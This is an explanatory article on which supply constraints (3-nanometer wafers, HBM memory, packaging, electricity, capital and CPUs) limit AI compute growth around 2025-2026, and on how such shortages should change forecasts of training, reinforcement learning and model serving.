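In March 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than processor dies, had limited the growth of AI compute in 2025. Chiam and colleagues argued that same month that TSMC's supply of 3-nanometer wafers had become one of the largest constraints, followed closely by memory, while the packaging constraint was easing.

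Chiam and colleagues' estimates suggest that 3-nanometer wafers could be even scarcer than memory for Rubin. A quarter of the wafers planned for phones would make only about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs, while a 25% fall in consumer devices would release enough DRAM for about two million. However, memory makers need time to convert ordinary DRAM production to HBM. Chiam and colleagues also expected NVIDIA to ship more Blackwell than Rubin GPUs in 2026. Blackwell doesn't use 3-nanometer wafers, so HBM could still have been the limit for most of the year's GPUs.

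Electricity supply can grow more slowly than AI compute without limiting it, as long as there is enough. AI uses a small part of all electricity and can outbid other users, as it does for CPUs, and each new generation of chips does more work per watt. A local lack of grid connections can still delay individual sites. Others consider electricity the main limit. A Stanford course page shows energy capacity growing 15% a year, chip production 45% and demand for compute 310%, and concludes that compute can grow only as fast as energy.

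Dylan Patel takes the opposite view. According to *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*, an online summary of his arguments, he thinks the United States can add 20 gigawatts a year, partly with gas turbines, and expects processors and memory to be the limits by 2030. His firm sells research on chip supply, which may make him more attentive to those limits.

A shortage of capital could slow growth before a shortage of chips does. The Information calls capital the main bottleneck in an article about a panel with executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. It cites NVIDIA's chief executive, who has said a gigawatt of data center capacity costs up to $50 billion. The executives on the panel would notice a lack of capital early, because their companies have to borrow much of what they spend.

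Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches a different conclusion. Investors committed nearly $50 billion in debt to data centers and chips for Anthropic, under a plan the company announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Chips accounted for $34.5 billion of the debt, and Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that protection at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion.

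This is strong evidence that a leading lab could borrow in 2026, but it is only one case, and most of the loans depended on suppliers that profit from the sale. Lenders might also become more cautious if revenue stopped growing. Expensive memory adds to the risk because a lab has to borrow more for each gigawatt.

The main limit has moved from packaging to HBM and processor wafers within about two years, and Patel expects it to move to lithography machines by 2028 or 2029. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) suggests that growth will slow whichever part is scarce. AI grew quickly partly by taking over factories that already made chips for games and other products, and some advantages like this will eventually run out. AI could then grow only as fast as companies build new factories and improve chip designs.

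CPUs are less likely than memory or processor wafers to be the main limit on total compute. AI companies can outbid other CPU buyers at little cost, use servers they already own, and choose among more suppliers. CPU shortages could still slow particular kinds of work.

### What this means for forecasts

Many forecasts of AI progress assume that compute will keep growing at its recent rate. A shortage can delay that growth once or slow it every year. A doubling of memory prices causes a one-time delay of about three months. If growth instead fell from 2.6x to 2.0x a year, the delay would reach 6.6 months after two years and keep increasing.

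Forecasts of compute growth based on spending should account for price changes. If a lab spends four times as much as the year before but equipment for the same amount of compute costs 30% more, it gets only 3.1 times as much compute.

Pretraining needs few CPUs and no caches for users, so a shortage affects it mainly through the number and price of GPUs. A lab can protect its largest training run by taking GPUs from other work. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving its models. If the same total had bought 23% less compute, Anthropic would have had to cut compute for serving by 58% to leave training and research unchanged, or cut training and research by 38% to leave serving unchanged.

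Training compute for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, almost twice as fast as the computing power of all chips. This gap is a bigger problem for forecasts of those runs than memory prices. Labs can sustain it by training for longer or using a growing share of the world's chips. OpenAI's compute, for example, grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world total tripled, according to Epoch AI. But labs can't extend training or increase their share forever. If growth in training compute had to slow from 5 to 2.6 times a year, training compute would be almost ten months behind the old trend after two years, even without a new shortage.

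Forecasters who only count a lab's GPUs would miss a slowdown in reinforcement learning caused by a shortage of CPUs. A lab with enough CPUs to run sandboxes for only 80% of its planned attempts, for example, would train its agents more slowly. It would probably use the free GPUs for something else, so the shortage would change what it trains more than how much compute it uses. Sandboxes are cheap compared with GPUs, so the shortfall should last only until the lab can get more CPUs. Forecasts of agents' abilities should therefore allow for a delay of months.

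Companies that serve agents need GPUs, memory for caches and CPUs for tools at once, and their users have already noticed a lack of capacity. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that Anthropic's paying customers faced usage limits and outages because its servers couldn't keep up. Providers can reduce the load by sending easy questions to smaller models, as an expert explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*.

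These measures limit how much people use AI more than what the best models can do. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage, large models will become more expensive and most users will switch to smaller ones, which are improving fast enough to soon match today's best models. Forecasts of AI's economic effects should therefore extrapolate serving capacity and prices, because test scores don't show how many people can afford to use a model.

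Labs' own researchers compete for the same capacity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. At that rate, use would grow more than 300-fold in a year, far faster than any estimate of supply growth, so either the growth has to slow or the agents have to take compute from training and customers. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's compute.
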